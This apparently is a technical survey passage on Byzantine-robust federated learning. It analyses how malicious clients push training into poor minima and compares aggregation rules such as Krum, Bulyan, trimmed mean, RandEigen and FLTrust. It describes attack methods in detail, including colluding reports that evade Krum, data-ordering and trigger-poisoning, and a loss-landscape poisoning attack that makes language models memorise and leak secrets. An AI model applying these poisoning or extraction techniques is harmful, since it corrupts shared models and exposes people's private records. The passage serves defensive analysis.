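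Recent work on malicious clients mostly bounds the gradient alone. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) and *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) both prove that the squared gradient shrinks to a floor proportional to $\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ again measures how much honest clients' gradients differ. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), on an optimiser that orthogonalises its momentum, includes a theorem that assumes the loss is second-order smooth. This assumption improves the optimisation terms in the bound, but the theorem still bounds only the gradient, not the curvature, and the floor caused by malicious clients stays the same.

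*Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes the floor. The server keeps a running average of each client's reports and uses only the signs of the averages, so the noise in honest reports fades and a malicious report can't gain influence by being large. If the honest clients outweigh the malicious ones in every direction, and the honest reports are correct on average, the model converges to the set of points where the true gradient is zero. This set excludes false minima on a slope, such as $\theta=0.05$ in the double well, but it can include saddles and crests. For the double well, it consists of the minima at $-1$ and $1$ and the crest at $0$.

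## How a small early push can lead to a poor minimum

Malicious clients must keep sending erroneous gradients to hold the model at a false minimum, but they can stop once the model is in the basin of a poor minimum. How hard they must push to get it there depends on where the model is when they start.

### A tilted double well

One parameter is enough to show this. The loss below is an illustration and doesn't represent any real network:

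$$F(w) = \tfrac14 (w^2-1)^2 + 0.1\,w, \qquad F'(w) = w^3 - w + 0.1.$$

The extra term tilts the double well, so its two minima no longer have the same loss. The good minimum is at $w\approx-1.05$, with a loss of about $-0.10$, and the poor one is at $w\approx0.95$, with a loss of about $0.10$. A local maximum at $w\approx0.10$ separates their basins.

Suppose training starts at $w=0.05$, just on the good side of the ridge. The gradient there is about 0.05, so honest descent moves the model left. An error of exactly $-0.05$ would cancel the gradient and create a false minimum. A slightly more negative error reverses the sign of the aggregate, so the model moves right. The honest gradient shrinks as the model approaches the ridge and reaches zero there. Past the ridge, descent on the honest gradients leads towards the poor minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an error of $-0.1$, the model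 crosses the ridge in eight rounds.

The malicious clients need a larger error if they start the attack later. After ten honest rounds from the same starting point, they need an error above 0.13, and after twenty they need 0.32. By round 29 the model has passed the steepest part of the slope, at $w\approx-0.58$, and from then on they need more than about 0.485, the same as if training had converged. An attacker limited to an error of 0.1 must therefore start within the first seven rounds.

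Where training ends also depends on where it starts. If $w$ starts uniformly at random between $-1$ and $1$, honest training ends at the poor minimum 45% of the time, so a poor minimum isn't proof of an attack. An attacker with $\Delta=0.1$ can raise that share to 50%, and one with $\Delta=0.3$ can raise it to about 60%. If $\Delta$ is above 0.485, the attacker can steer training to the poor minimum from any starting point in this range.

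To leave the poor minimum, the model needs a push of more than 0.285 back over the ridge, which noise in the aggregate might provide. If that noise has standard deviation 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a rough diffusion estimate suggests that the model escapes the poor minimum about fifty times faster than the good one. The escape is faster only because the poor minimum has the higher training loss, which makes the ridge lower from that side.

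Neural networks can have local minima with high loss. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) constructs one for small ReLU networks on any linearly separable dataset. For at least half the examples, every unit outputs zero and stays at zero under small changes to the weights. The network already classifies the rest with enough margin that they contribute no gradient. The loss is above one half, and no small step reduces it. The paper also gives an example in which a small network will probably get stuck at a local minimum, while a large enough one will probably reach a global minimum. For large networks, then, the more worrying poor minima are those that fit the training data perfectly.

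### Bad global minima

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that poor minima are easy to reach from a bad starting point. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained a network on these copies until it had memorised the labels, or come as close as its architecture allowed. Then they trained the same network on the original images with correct labels.

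ResNet18, an image classifier, had the following average test accuracies on CIFAR-10 over five runs. Training accuracy was above 99.99% in every case.

| Method used on the correct labels | Random start | Start fitted to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation (random crops and flips) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With an L2 penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
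| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, two models that fit the training data perfectly differed by almost 29 points in accuracy on new images. The pattern held across four architectures and four datasets, with accuracy falling by up to 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Each regularisation or training technique removed most of the gap on its own, and any two together nearly eliminated it.

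Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery to changes in the landscape far from any minimum, but they do not identify the exact mechanism. Step size may explain part of the recovery, because they used the same learning rates throughout and a momentum of 0.9 makes each gradient's total effect about ten times larger. They also found that plain SGD settled close to the bad start, moving about a fifth of the final parameter vector's length, compared with 95% from a random start. They did not measure curvature or loss barriers, so their evidence that the endpoint is a minimum is the perfect training accuracy.

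Liu and colleagues manipulated only the initialisation, not the gradients. The manipulation was also large and prolonged, since the network had to memorise a whole dataset of random labels. Under plain averaging, a single client could imitate it by making the aggregate equal the gradient on randomly labelled data. Under a robust aggregation rule, the honest gradients would oppose the memorisation at every step, and it is unclear whether a small $\Delta$ would be enough. The result applies more directly to a run that starts from somebody else's checkpoint, since the supplier chose the initialisation.

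### When early training fixes the outcome

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when the ordinary randomness of SGD stops affecting which minimum a network reaches. They trained a network for $k$ steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and augmentations. They then measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two finished networks. The barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error at its ends, and they treated anything below two percentage points as no barrier. (The same calculation on the loss gives about 0.26 for the tilted double well.)

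When they made the copies at the start of training, every network except the smallest had a large barrier, with error in between as bad as guessing. The barrier disappeared when they copied the networks a little later. On CIFAR-10, copying 3% of the way through training was enough for ResNet-20, and 1.5% was enough for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it took 20% for ResNet-50 and 16% for Inception-v3. These figures use test error. With training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point they tried. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so they repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks with full-length training after the split and got nearly the same results.

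This supports the idea that early training determines the basin, but it doesn't give a time after which a run is safe. Noise pushes in all directions and largely averages out, whereas malicious clients can push the same way every round. In the tilted double well, we can't predict the effect of a steady push of 0.5 from the fact that noise is too weak to cross the ridge. The networks on either side of a barrier also had similar accuracy, so changing basins isn't harmful in itself.

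Yan, Wang and Li (2021), in *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning*, found that a shortage of data early in training can do lasting harm. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 64 clients, 12 of which took part in each round. Each client started with only a fraction of its data, such as 30%, and later switched to all of it. If the switch came as late as about round 20, the final accuracy was clearly lower than in a normal run, and further training didn't close the gap. The learning rate shrank every round in these runs, but the effect also appeared when it was constant. The effect also persisted when they changed the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, much as an L2 penalty does. The regularisation that largely rescued Liu and colleagues' networks may therefore not repair every kind of bad start.

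Yan and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Fisher information, roughly the average squared length of the gradient when the labels come from the model's own predictions. They used it as an approximate measure of curvature, and it rose sharply early in training and then fell. They conclude that small gradient errors in this period can do irreversible damage. However, their experiments withheld honest data rather than adding errors, and they didn't test whether the damaged runs ended in a different basin. Later work builds on the idea. For example, *Carpe Diem* (2025) concerns contracts that take critical periods into account when rewarding clients. But nobody seems to have published a test in which malicious clients push a large network early and then leave, honest clients finish the run, and researchers measure the barrier between that run and a clean one.

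### Genuine examples in a harmful order

An attacker may be able to bias training without a single false example or false gradient. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, considered an attacker who controls the software or storage that feeds data to the training program. One pass over $N$ batches moves the parameters from $\theta_1$ to approximately

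$$\theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\nabla L_k,$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$, $H_j$ is its Hessian, and everything is evaluated at $\theta_1$. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second is not. With two batches, one order gives $H_2\nabla L_1$ and the other gives $H_1\nabla L_2$. The effect over one pass is small when the learning rate is small, but an attacker can repeat it.

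Maximising the second sum directly takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues used a shortcut. The attacker collects the data during the first epoch (a full pass over the dataset), trains a small substitute model on it, and then sorts the data by the substitute's loss, for example from easy to hard. Reordering whole batches cut test accuracy by 10 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 25 points on CIFAR-100, while training accuracy stayed above 99%. It had almost no effect on a news classification task.

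Resampling the data every epoch prevented most of this damage. Reordering then lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. This suggests that much of the original drop in accuracy came from repeatedly showing the model the same stored batches, and that their order mattered less. Moving individual examples between batches was far more destructive. It reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy nearly to the level of random guessing, and resampling did not prevent that.

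A single attacked epoch can also have a lasting effect. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered the batches only in epoch 10, accuracy was still three points lower at epoch 100. They didn't measure curvature or barriers, so the model might have reached a worse minimum or might still have been recovering.

Another experiment used genuine images chosen because their gradients resembled those of images carrying a hidden trigger. In the best case, where the attacker had access to the model, the trigger then produced the attacker's chosen label 91% of the time, and accuracy on clean images changed very little. Clients given such images would all be running honest code, but if one compromised data service supplies most clients, their gradients can share the same bias. Robust aggregation that assumes malicious clients are a minority then no longer protects the run.

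### Steering judged by accuracy

Several attacks on federated learning steer the shared model towards a bad model the attacker chose in advance. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, use past models to predict the next one, then fine-tune the prediction into a nearby model with low accuracy. The attack can also aim for a limited drop in accuracy, which is harder to notice. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses control theory for the same purpose, with goals such as reducing accuracy by 10%. Malicious clients adjust their updates so the shared model approaches a poisoned reference model at a chosen speed.

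These attacks show that malicious clients can steer a training run. But the clients aim for a certain level of accuracy, which a model can have without being at a minimum.

Pictures of a loss landscape can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that stays just inside the region a defence accepts. Its loss-landscape figure is a schematic, and it measures the attack's success as one minus test accuracy. Only Frankle and colleagues measured barriers and only Yan and colleagues estimated curvature, and neither group studied an attacker.

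### Flat directions and sharpness

A barrier on a straight line doesn't always mean that two minima are separate. Consider

$$F(x,y)=\tfrac14(x^2+y^2-1)^2.$$

Along the line $y=0$, this loss is the untilted double well, with a crest between minima at $-1$ and $1$. In the plane, the minima form a circle, and the model can move around it at zero loss. Malicious clients need an error of more than 0.385 to push the model over the crest, but an error of any size can move it around the circle, because the honest gradient along the circle is zero. With $\Delta=0.01$ and a learning rate of 0.1, moving halfway around takes about 3,100 rounds. If the malicious clients stop at any point, the model stays there.

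Real networks seem to have such paths. Frankle and colleagues note that earlier researchers had connected minima reached from different random starts by curved paths of nearly constant error. According to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), both training and test loss are roughly constant along these paths. Moving a model along one would therefore do little harm to its average performance, but could still change its behaviour on a few inputs, which is enough for a targeted attack.

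A flat valley through extra dimensions can help an attacker reach a bad solution, but it can also make it harder to keep the model there. If we add the tilt $0.1x$ to the circular valley, malicious clients can move the model from the good side to the poor side with an error just above 0.1, compared with 0.485 in one dimension. But the poor point is now a saddle, because the loss falls along the valley in both directions from it. Once the malicious clients leave, a little noise is enough to start the model moving back towards the good side.

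Weight decay adds a tilt of this kind, but it is small at usual strengths. With the coefficient of 0.0005 that Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, weight decay contributes a gradient of norm 0.01 when the parameter vector has norm 20. Malicious clients with a larger $\Delta$ could cancel that.

A solution is sharp if the loss curves steeply upwards around it. Defenders can't reliably distinguish harmful solutions from good ones by curvature alone, because the same model can be sharp or flat depending on how its parameters are scaled. In the two-weight network with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, every point with $ab=1$ is a minimum and gives the same output for every input. The largest curvature at these points is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 100 at $(10,0.1)$. A useful comparison would have to correct for scale. Liu and colleagues found that their bad models had larger weights and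 were easier to fool with small changes to an image. These results fit the idea that bad solutions are more fragile, but they concern weight size and input changes rather than sharpness.

### Loss Landscape Poisoning

The most direct recent claim about sharpness comes from *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on privacy. It describes a targeted attack that makes a language model memorise a secret, such as an identity number, that the attacker has never seen. The attacker knows only the record's format and trains the model to give a high loss to wrong values in that format, while an honest client's training lowers the loss on the true value. The paper argues that these two effects together create a sharp minimum at the secret, and that the attacker can later extract the secret by querying the model.

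In the federated experiments, one of ten clients was malicious and the server used a plain weighted average. Al Mamun and colleagues targeted 100 synthetic secrets held by other clients in each of nine language models with 82 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack raised the share of secrets that the models gave a probability above one half from 0–7% to 83–100%. When attackers could only contribute examples to a centrally trained model, the share reached 54–100%.

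Average general performance on six standard benchmarks changed by at most 0.6 points for eight of the nine federated models. The ninth, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 52.8% to 49.0%, so the attack is sometimes visible in benchmark scores.

The extraction results are much stronger than the evidence for a sharp minimum. Al Mamun and colleagues mainly compared the loss on the true secret with the loss on similar strings, and in successful attacks the first was about 1% to 6% of the second. This shows that the loss changes steeply between possible outputs of one model, but sharpness usually refers to how the loss changes with the parameters. They also moved the parameters of a 124-million-parameter model in two random directions, but they plotted the loss on the secret record, not the whole training loss. They did not compute a Hessian or measure the loss barrier between the poisoned model and a clean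 one.

The attack may be better described as moving the model along a flat direction of the loss. Honest data contain almost no information about wrong identity numbers, so honest gradients do little to counteract a change in how the model treats those numbers, and these gradients favour the true number. This would also explain why the attack works on models that already had extensive training and had presumably settled into a basin long before. If so, the memorised secret might persist after the malicious client leaves, but the experiments didn't include a period of honest training afterwards.

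Al Mamun and colleagues also claim that the attack can get around differential privacy, a method that clips each example's gradient and adds noise to limit what a model reveals about any one record. The noise stopped the model from producing the secret directly, but the attacker could still rank candidate numbers by how much the loss rose around each one. The true secret ranked first only at noise levels too low to give any formal privacy guarantee. At the strongest setting, it was only somewhere in the top 100, and the model was much worse.

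Four federated defences were tested against the same attack on the smaller GPT-2 model. Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, kept the malicious update and discarded honest ones. FreqFed, which checks updates for unusual frequency patterns, also missed it. Mesas, which applies several statistical tests, caught the malicious client but also rejected several honest clients. AlignIns, which compares the direction of each update with that of the aggregate, caught the malicious client without rejecting any honest clients. An attacker who knew about AlignIns could try to craft an update whose direction passes its check.

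## Choosing a rule for combining the gradients

The server's aggregation rule largely determines the gradient error bound $\Delta$, which determines how much of the landscape malicious clients can use. The robust rules below differ in how large an error they allow, how many honest clients they need and how long they take to compute.

### Seven reports of one coordinate

Suppose seven clients report one coordinate of the gradient. The five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, whose mean is 1.02. The two malicious clients each send −10. The plain average of all seven values is −2.13, so the model would move the wrong way.

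The coordinate-wise median takes the middle reported value for each coordinate, which is 0.9 here. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $f=2$, it averages 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 to get 0.87. Both rules need an honest majority, $n\ge 2f+1$, and take time roughly proportional to $nd$, like the plain average. Only the trimmed mean needs a value for $f$.

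The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. The mean minimises the total *squared* distance, which is why one remote report can move it so far. On a line, the geometric median equals the ordinary median, 0.9. In more dimensions, the server approximates it by repeatedly averaging the reports with weights inversely proportional to their distance from the current estimate. The geometric median also needs $n \ge 2f+1$, and each pass takes about $nd$ operations. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) describes the rule as strong in theory but potentially demanding in computation at scale.

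Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, scores each report by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then returns the whole report of the client with the smallest score. With seven clients and $f=2$, each report has three such neighbours. The report of 0.9 scores $0.01+0.04+0.04=0.09$, the report of 1.0 scores 0.11, and each −10 scores more than 200, so Krum returns 0.9. Krum requires $n\ge 2f+3$, so seven clients is the minimum for $f=2$. It takes time of order $n^2(d+\log n)$ because it compares every pair of reports.

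All of these answers have the right sign, but none equals the honest mean of 1.02. The two low reports shift the middle of the list downwards, causing an error of 0.12 for the median and Krum and 0.15 for the trimmed mean. These errors are large enough to create a false minimum. If we subtract 0.92 from every honest report, the honest mean is 0.10, but the median and Krum return −0.02 and the trimmed mean returns −0.05.

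The malicious clients don't need to send an outlier. If they both send 0.7, matching the lowest honest report, the median and trimmed mean give the same answers as before. Krum does worse and now returns 0.7, because the three identical reports are so close together.

### What Byzantine resilience guarantees

Blanchard and colleagues also gave the field its first widely used definition of a safe rule. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $R$ the rule's output. A rule is $(\alpha,f)$-Byzantine resilient, for some angle $\alpha$ below 90°, if with up to $f$ malicious clients

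$$\langle \mathbb{E}R,\, g\rangle \ge (1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2 > 0,$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the honest clients' sampling noise. A second condition limits the size of $R$: the averages of $\|R\|^2$, $\|R\|^3$ and $\|R\|^4$ must not exceed fixed combinations of the corresponding averages for an honest report. Under further assumptions on the loss and the learning rate, the two conditions imply that training reaches a region where the gradient is zero.

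A rule can be Byzantine resilient and still let malicious clients push the model steadily towards another basin. Suppose $g=(1,0)$ and the rule returns $(1,10)$. The first condition holds even with $\alpha=0$, although nearly all of the step is perpendicular to $g$. The second condition also allows this output if honest reports are noisy enough to have a length of about 10 themselves.

The proof for Krum also requires the noise in honest reports to be small compared with the true gradient $g$. If each coordinate of an honest report has standard deviation $\sigma$, the condition is $\eta(n,f)\sqrt d\,\sigma < \|g\|$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with $n$ and $f$. For 50 clients and $f=5$, $\eta$ is about 12.6. With $\sigma=0.01$ and a million parameters, an honest report is typically 10 away from the true gradient, so the proof applies only where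 the true gradient is longer than 126. To cover gradients of length 1, each client would need a batch about 16,000 times larger. Near a minimum or saddle point, the gradient shrinks towards zero but sampling noise usually doesn't, so the guarantee stops holding where false minima form.

In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) describe this noise requirement as the only verifiable way in the literature to establish $(\alpha,f)$-resilience. They prove that no rule can meet it once honest clients add random noise for privacy. Their weaker version applies only where the gradient norm exceeds a threshold, and it guarantees convergence only until the norm falls to that threshold. They also find that larger batches, which matter little for privacy or resilience alone, help considerably when training combines the two.

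### One large disagreement or a million small ones

Krum and the geometric median both reduce the difference between two reported gradients to a single distance. That distance can be the same whether the gradients differ slightly in many coordinates or greatly in one. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) showed how much information this loses in high dimensions.

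Suppose a model has a million parameters and the noise in honest reports has standard deviation 0.01 in each coordinate. The squared distance between an honest report and the true gradient is about $10^6\times 0.01^2=100$, and between two honest reports it is about 200. A malicious client sends the average of the honest reports but adds $\gamma$ to one coordinate, so its squared distance to an honest report is about $100+\gamma^2$. For any $\gamma$ up to 10, this report is at least as close to the honest reports as they are to each other. At $\gamma=10$, the coordinate has moved by 1,000 standard deviations, and if the server applied this report with a learning rate of 0.1, the corresponding weight would change by 1 in a single round.

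Collusion makes the attack stronger against Krum. Suppose 27 of 57 clients are malicious and all send the same vector. Krum scores each report by its distances to its 28 nearest neighbours, and for a malicious report, 26 of these are identical copies at distance zero. Only the distances to two honest reports add to its score, so Krum still selects it for $\gamma$ up to about 52. With the smallest permitted $n$, this limit grows like $10\sqrt f$. The attackers don't need to see the honest reports, since they can estimate the gradient from their own data and add $\gamma$ to that.

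El Mhamdi and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits (MNIST) with a network of about 80,000 parameters. They attacked Krum, the medoid and an exhaustive rule that averages the most tightly grouped $n-f$ reports. The medoid is the report with the smallest total distance to the others. It is similar to the geometric median but takes less computation. They tested Krum and the medoid with 27 malicious and 30 honest clients, and the exhaustive rule with five malicious and six honest clients.

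The attack on MNIST lasted only the first 50 rounds. With Krum and the medoid, the model was still ineffective 950 rounds later, while with the exhaustive rule it recovered. The learning rate fell by less than 10% over the whole run, so slower steps don't explain the failure to recover. This is the closest experiment to the early push described above, because the attack ended and honest training did not undo the damage. But El Mhamdi and colleagues reported only accuracy, not gradients, curvature or barriers, so we can't tell whether the model was in a poor minimum or on a flat stretch where a very large weight had made part of the network inactive.

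The CIFAR-10 experiments used a convolutional network with about a million parameters, and the attack never stopped. With 18 malicious clients against 21 honest ones, Krum's accuracy was down by 33% at round 1,000, and the medoid never produced a useful model. The exhaustive rule preserved accuracy, but it was tested with larger batches and only 11 clients, so its result isn't directly comparable. The exhaustive rule is also impractical with many clients. With 57 clients and $f=27$, it would have to check about $1.4\times10^{16}$ groups, which would take more than five months per round at a billion groups a second.

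### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues' own defence, Bulyan, adds a coordinate-by-coordinate check to a distance-based rule such as Krum:

1. Run the base rule, move the report it selects (or the one nearest its output) to a shortlist, and repeat on the remaining reports until the shortlist has $n-2f$ members.
2. In each coordinate, find the shortlist's median and average the $n-4f$ values closest to it.

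Bulyan needs $n\ge 4f+3$. The shortlist then has at least $2f+3$ members, of which at most $f$ are malicious, so its median lies between honest values. Step 2 drops the $2f$ values farthest from the median. At least $f$ of these are honest, so a malicious value is kept only if it is no farther from the median than some honest values. Step 2 would therefore drop a spike of 10 in a coordinate where honest reports vary by 0.01.

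The published description of Bulyan has a gap. El Mhamdi and colleagues state that the base rule always has at least $2f+3$ reports, but only $2f+1$ are left by the last selection. An implementation of Bulyan with Krum therefore has to specify how it scores reports when fewer than $2f+3$ remain. The argument about step 2 doesn't depend on that choice.

In the tests, nine of 39 clients were malicious, the most that Bulyan permits. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bulyan matched averaging only the honest reports. Krum and the medoid failed on MNIST at a learning rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack but trained more slowly. With no attackers, Bulyan set to $f=9$ also trained more slowly than averaging, but the difference was small once batches reached 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. If Bulyan uses Krum as its base rule and stores the distances, it takes about $n^2d$ operations, the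 same order as Krum.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that each coordinate of Bulyan's output stays within order $\sigma_{\text{all}}/\sqrt d$ of an honest report, where $\sigma_{\text{all}}$ is the standard deviation of the whole vector. In the running example that is $10/1000=0.01$, the ordinary spread of one coordinate. But an attacker who shifts all million coordinates by 0.01 still produces an error of length 10. Bulyan stops the attacker from concentrating the error in one coordinate, but doesn't guarantee a smaller total error.

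### Filtering by direction

Iterative filtering, or spectral filtering, looks for malicious reports that shift the mean in the same direction. If a fraction $\epsilon=f/n$ of the reports shifts the mean by $\delta$, those reports must lie about $\delta/\epsilon$ away from the rest, which adds about $\epsilon(\delta/\epsilon)^2=\delta^2/\epsilon$ to the variance in that direction. A harmful shift therefore produces unusually large variance along some direction, even when no single coordinate looks odd.

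The original algorithms find this direction from the full covariance matrix, at a cost of order $nd^2$ or worse. They also stop at a threshold that the operator has to work out beforehand from clean gradients. An attack called HiDRA exploits this by placing its reports just below the threshold. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, removed both problems with a version called RandEigen:

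1. Multiply the reports by a random matrix that compresses them to about $100\log d$ numbers each and roughly preserves the distances between them.
2. Find the direction in which the compressed reports vary most.
3. Measure how far each report lies from the mean in that direction. Remove it with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance.
4. Repeat until the largest variance stops changing, $2f$ passes are complete, or no more than $n-5f$ reports remain. Return the average of the original reports that survive.

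On the seven reports above, the first pass would certainly remove both values of −10. It would also remove each honest value with a probability between 36% and 45%, or about two of the five on average. Filtering works better when there are many clients and only a small share are malicious, because losing some honest reports then matters less.

RandEigen takes time proportional to $nd$, up to logarithmic factors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it was about 15 times faster than the earlier filter at 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times faster above 8,000 parameters. It mitigated all ten attacks they tried, including HiDRA, and reduced accuracy by at most 2% when there was no attack.

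The theory covers attacks in which at most 1/12 of the reports are malicious, although RandEigen also worked in experiments with 20%. The bound on its error is a multiple of the honest reports' standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. The multiple, $\sqrt{20}\,(2/\epsilon+2)$, doesn't grow with $d$, but it is large, at 116 when $\epsilon=1/12$ and 188 when $\epsilon=0.05$. It rises as the malicious share falls, so the bound must be far from tight for small attacks. Lee and colleagues also caution that an attack might succeed without biasing any single step much, and their defence doesn't address such attacks.

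### How Δ grows with the model

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate the median and trimmed mean can be when honest clients draw their data from one distribution. Their follow-up on saddle points, which introduced ByzantinePGD, restates those results and adds one for iterative filtering. Write $s$ for the number of examples each client holds and $\epsilon$ again for the malicious fraction. Yin and colleagues obtained these bounds, up to constants and logarithms:

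| Rule | Bound on Δ |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $\dfrac{\epsilon\sqrt d}{\sqrt s}+\dfrac{d}{\sqrt{ns}}+\dfrac{\sqrt d}{s}$ |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | $\dfrac{\epsilon d}{\sqrt s}+\dfrac{d}{\sqrt{ns}}$ |
| Iterative filtering | $\dfrac{\sqrt\epsilon}{\sqrt s}+\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{ns}}$ |
| Limit for any algorithm, on some problem | $\dfrac{\epsilon}{\sqrt s}+\dfrac{\sqrt d}{\sqrt{ns}}$ |

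The first term in each row is the damage that malicious clients do. For filtering, this term doesn't depend on $d$, but it shrinks only as $\sqrt\epsilon$, so cutting the malicious share by a factor of 100 cuts the term by a factor of 10. With 5% malicious clients, the first term for filtering is smaller than the median's once the model has more than 20 parameters, and smaller than the trimmed mean's once it has five. These comparisons ignore constants, but a neural network has far more parameters than either threshold.

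The middle terms come from sampling noise in the honest clients' data. The median's last term comes from skewed data, for which the median and mean differ even when every client is honest. For example, the five honest reports above have a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.02. Each report becomes less skewed as its client holds more examples. The last term does not change the order of the error if each client holds at least about as many examples as there are clients.

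The bounds for the two coordinate-wise rules also assume well-behaved noise in each coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that if we know only that the variance is bounded in every direction, the median and trimmed mean cannot guarantee an error below order $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$ times the standard deviation, while the best possible error is of order $\sqrt\epsilon$ times the standard deviation.

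A different definition gives bounds in which $d$ doesn't appear at all. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule $(f,\kappa)$-robust if its output $R$ satisfies

$$\|R-\bar x_S\|^2\le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for every set $S$ of $n-f$ reports $x_i$ with average $\bar x_S$. The right-hand side adds up the squared differences over all coordinates, so the size of the model is hidden in the honest clients' spread. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives constants. With 50 clients and $f=5$, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for Krum, 5.1 for the geometric median and 0.84 for the trimmed mean, and no rule can go below 0.125. Of these, only the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ falls to zero as $f/n$ does. Krum returns a single report, so it keeps that client's noise even when nobody attacks. Allouah and colleagues bring the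 weaker rules up to the optimal order by mixing neighbouring reports beforehand, a step that matters most when clients' data differ.

The running example has 50 clients, five of them malicious, and a million parameters with independent noise of 0.01 in each. By a rough calculation from these formulas, the malicious clients can make Krum select a report with an error of 11 in one coordinate. They can move the trimmed mean by about 2.1 and the coordinate-wise median by 1.4, spread over all coordinates. They can move the geometric median by 1.1, and can put all of that shift in one coordinate. A filter that stops when no direction varies more than it would among honest reports limits the shift to about 0.5.

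Filtering is better by a factor of three, far less than the factor of a thousand one might expect from $\sqrt d$. With only 45 honest reports in a million dimensions, chance alone makes the reports vary along some direction with a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of 0.01, and malicious reports can go undetected within that variation. Sampling noise also puts the average of the 45 honest reports about 1.5 away from the true gradient. An operator with few clients may therefore reduce $\Delta$ more by asking for larger batches than by changing the rule.

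### Clipping and trusted data

Norm clipping shortens any report longer than a limit $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then averages. If honest reports are within the limit, malicious ones can move the average by at most $2f\tau/n$. The rule takes about $nd$ operations and doesn't require $f$ as an input. In the seven-report example, a limit of 1.4 turns each −10 into −1.4, and the average is 0.33, which has the right sign but is only a third of the honest mean.

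The clipping limit must leave room for honest noise, whose length grows with $\sqrt d$, so model size affects clipping too. If all honest clients send exactly the same vector, the median and Krum return it, but malicious reports within the limit still shift a clipped average. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* uses this kind of example to show that centred clipping, which clips around a reference point, has no finite $\kappa$ when its limit is fixed. Clipping takes little computation, so it is practical to apply before another rule, but alone it provides a loose guarantee.

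All the rules so far compare clients with each other, so a malicious majority can defeat them. FLTrust instead compares each client's update with an update $g_0$ that the server computes on a small, clean dataset of its own. Each client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and $g_0$, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average. The result can't be longer than $g_0$ or point against it, however many clients are malicious.

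Zeno instead uses trusted data to estimate how much each report would reduce the loss if the server applied it. It subtracts a penalty for the report's length to get a score, then averages the reports with the highest scores.

Both rules depend on a sample that may be too small where precision matters most. Near a saddle, the true gradient is tiny and $g_0$ may be mostly sampling noise, so FLTrust would give more weight to clients whose errors happen to agree with the server's. In the tilted double well, the attack from $w=0.05$ raises the loss by only about 0.0013 over the whole climb to the ridge, and Zeno could miss that if its estimate is noisy. After the crossing, descent into the poor minimum reduces the loss, so Zeno would accept it.

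Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, reduced the trusted dataset to one example per class. The server runs these examples through each client's model and compares their representations just before the final classifier. A model that represents different classes in similar ways gets a high score, and the server discards the 30% of models with the highest scores. They tested this with 500 clients, 50 of whom took part in each round. When 15% of clients used the Little is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, FedGraM reached 72.6% accuracy and the trimmed mean reached 48.8%. When 5% of clients used it, the accuracies were 73.9% and 65.6%.

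These are the best accuracies reached during each run, so a model that collapsed later could still have scored well. FedGraM is also designed to stop only attacks that lower overall quality. Because its score excludes the final classifier, a malicious client could train the earlier layers honestly, corrupt only the classifier and receive an honest client's score.
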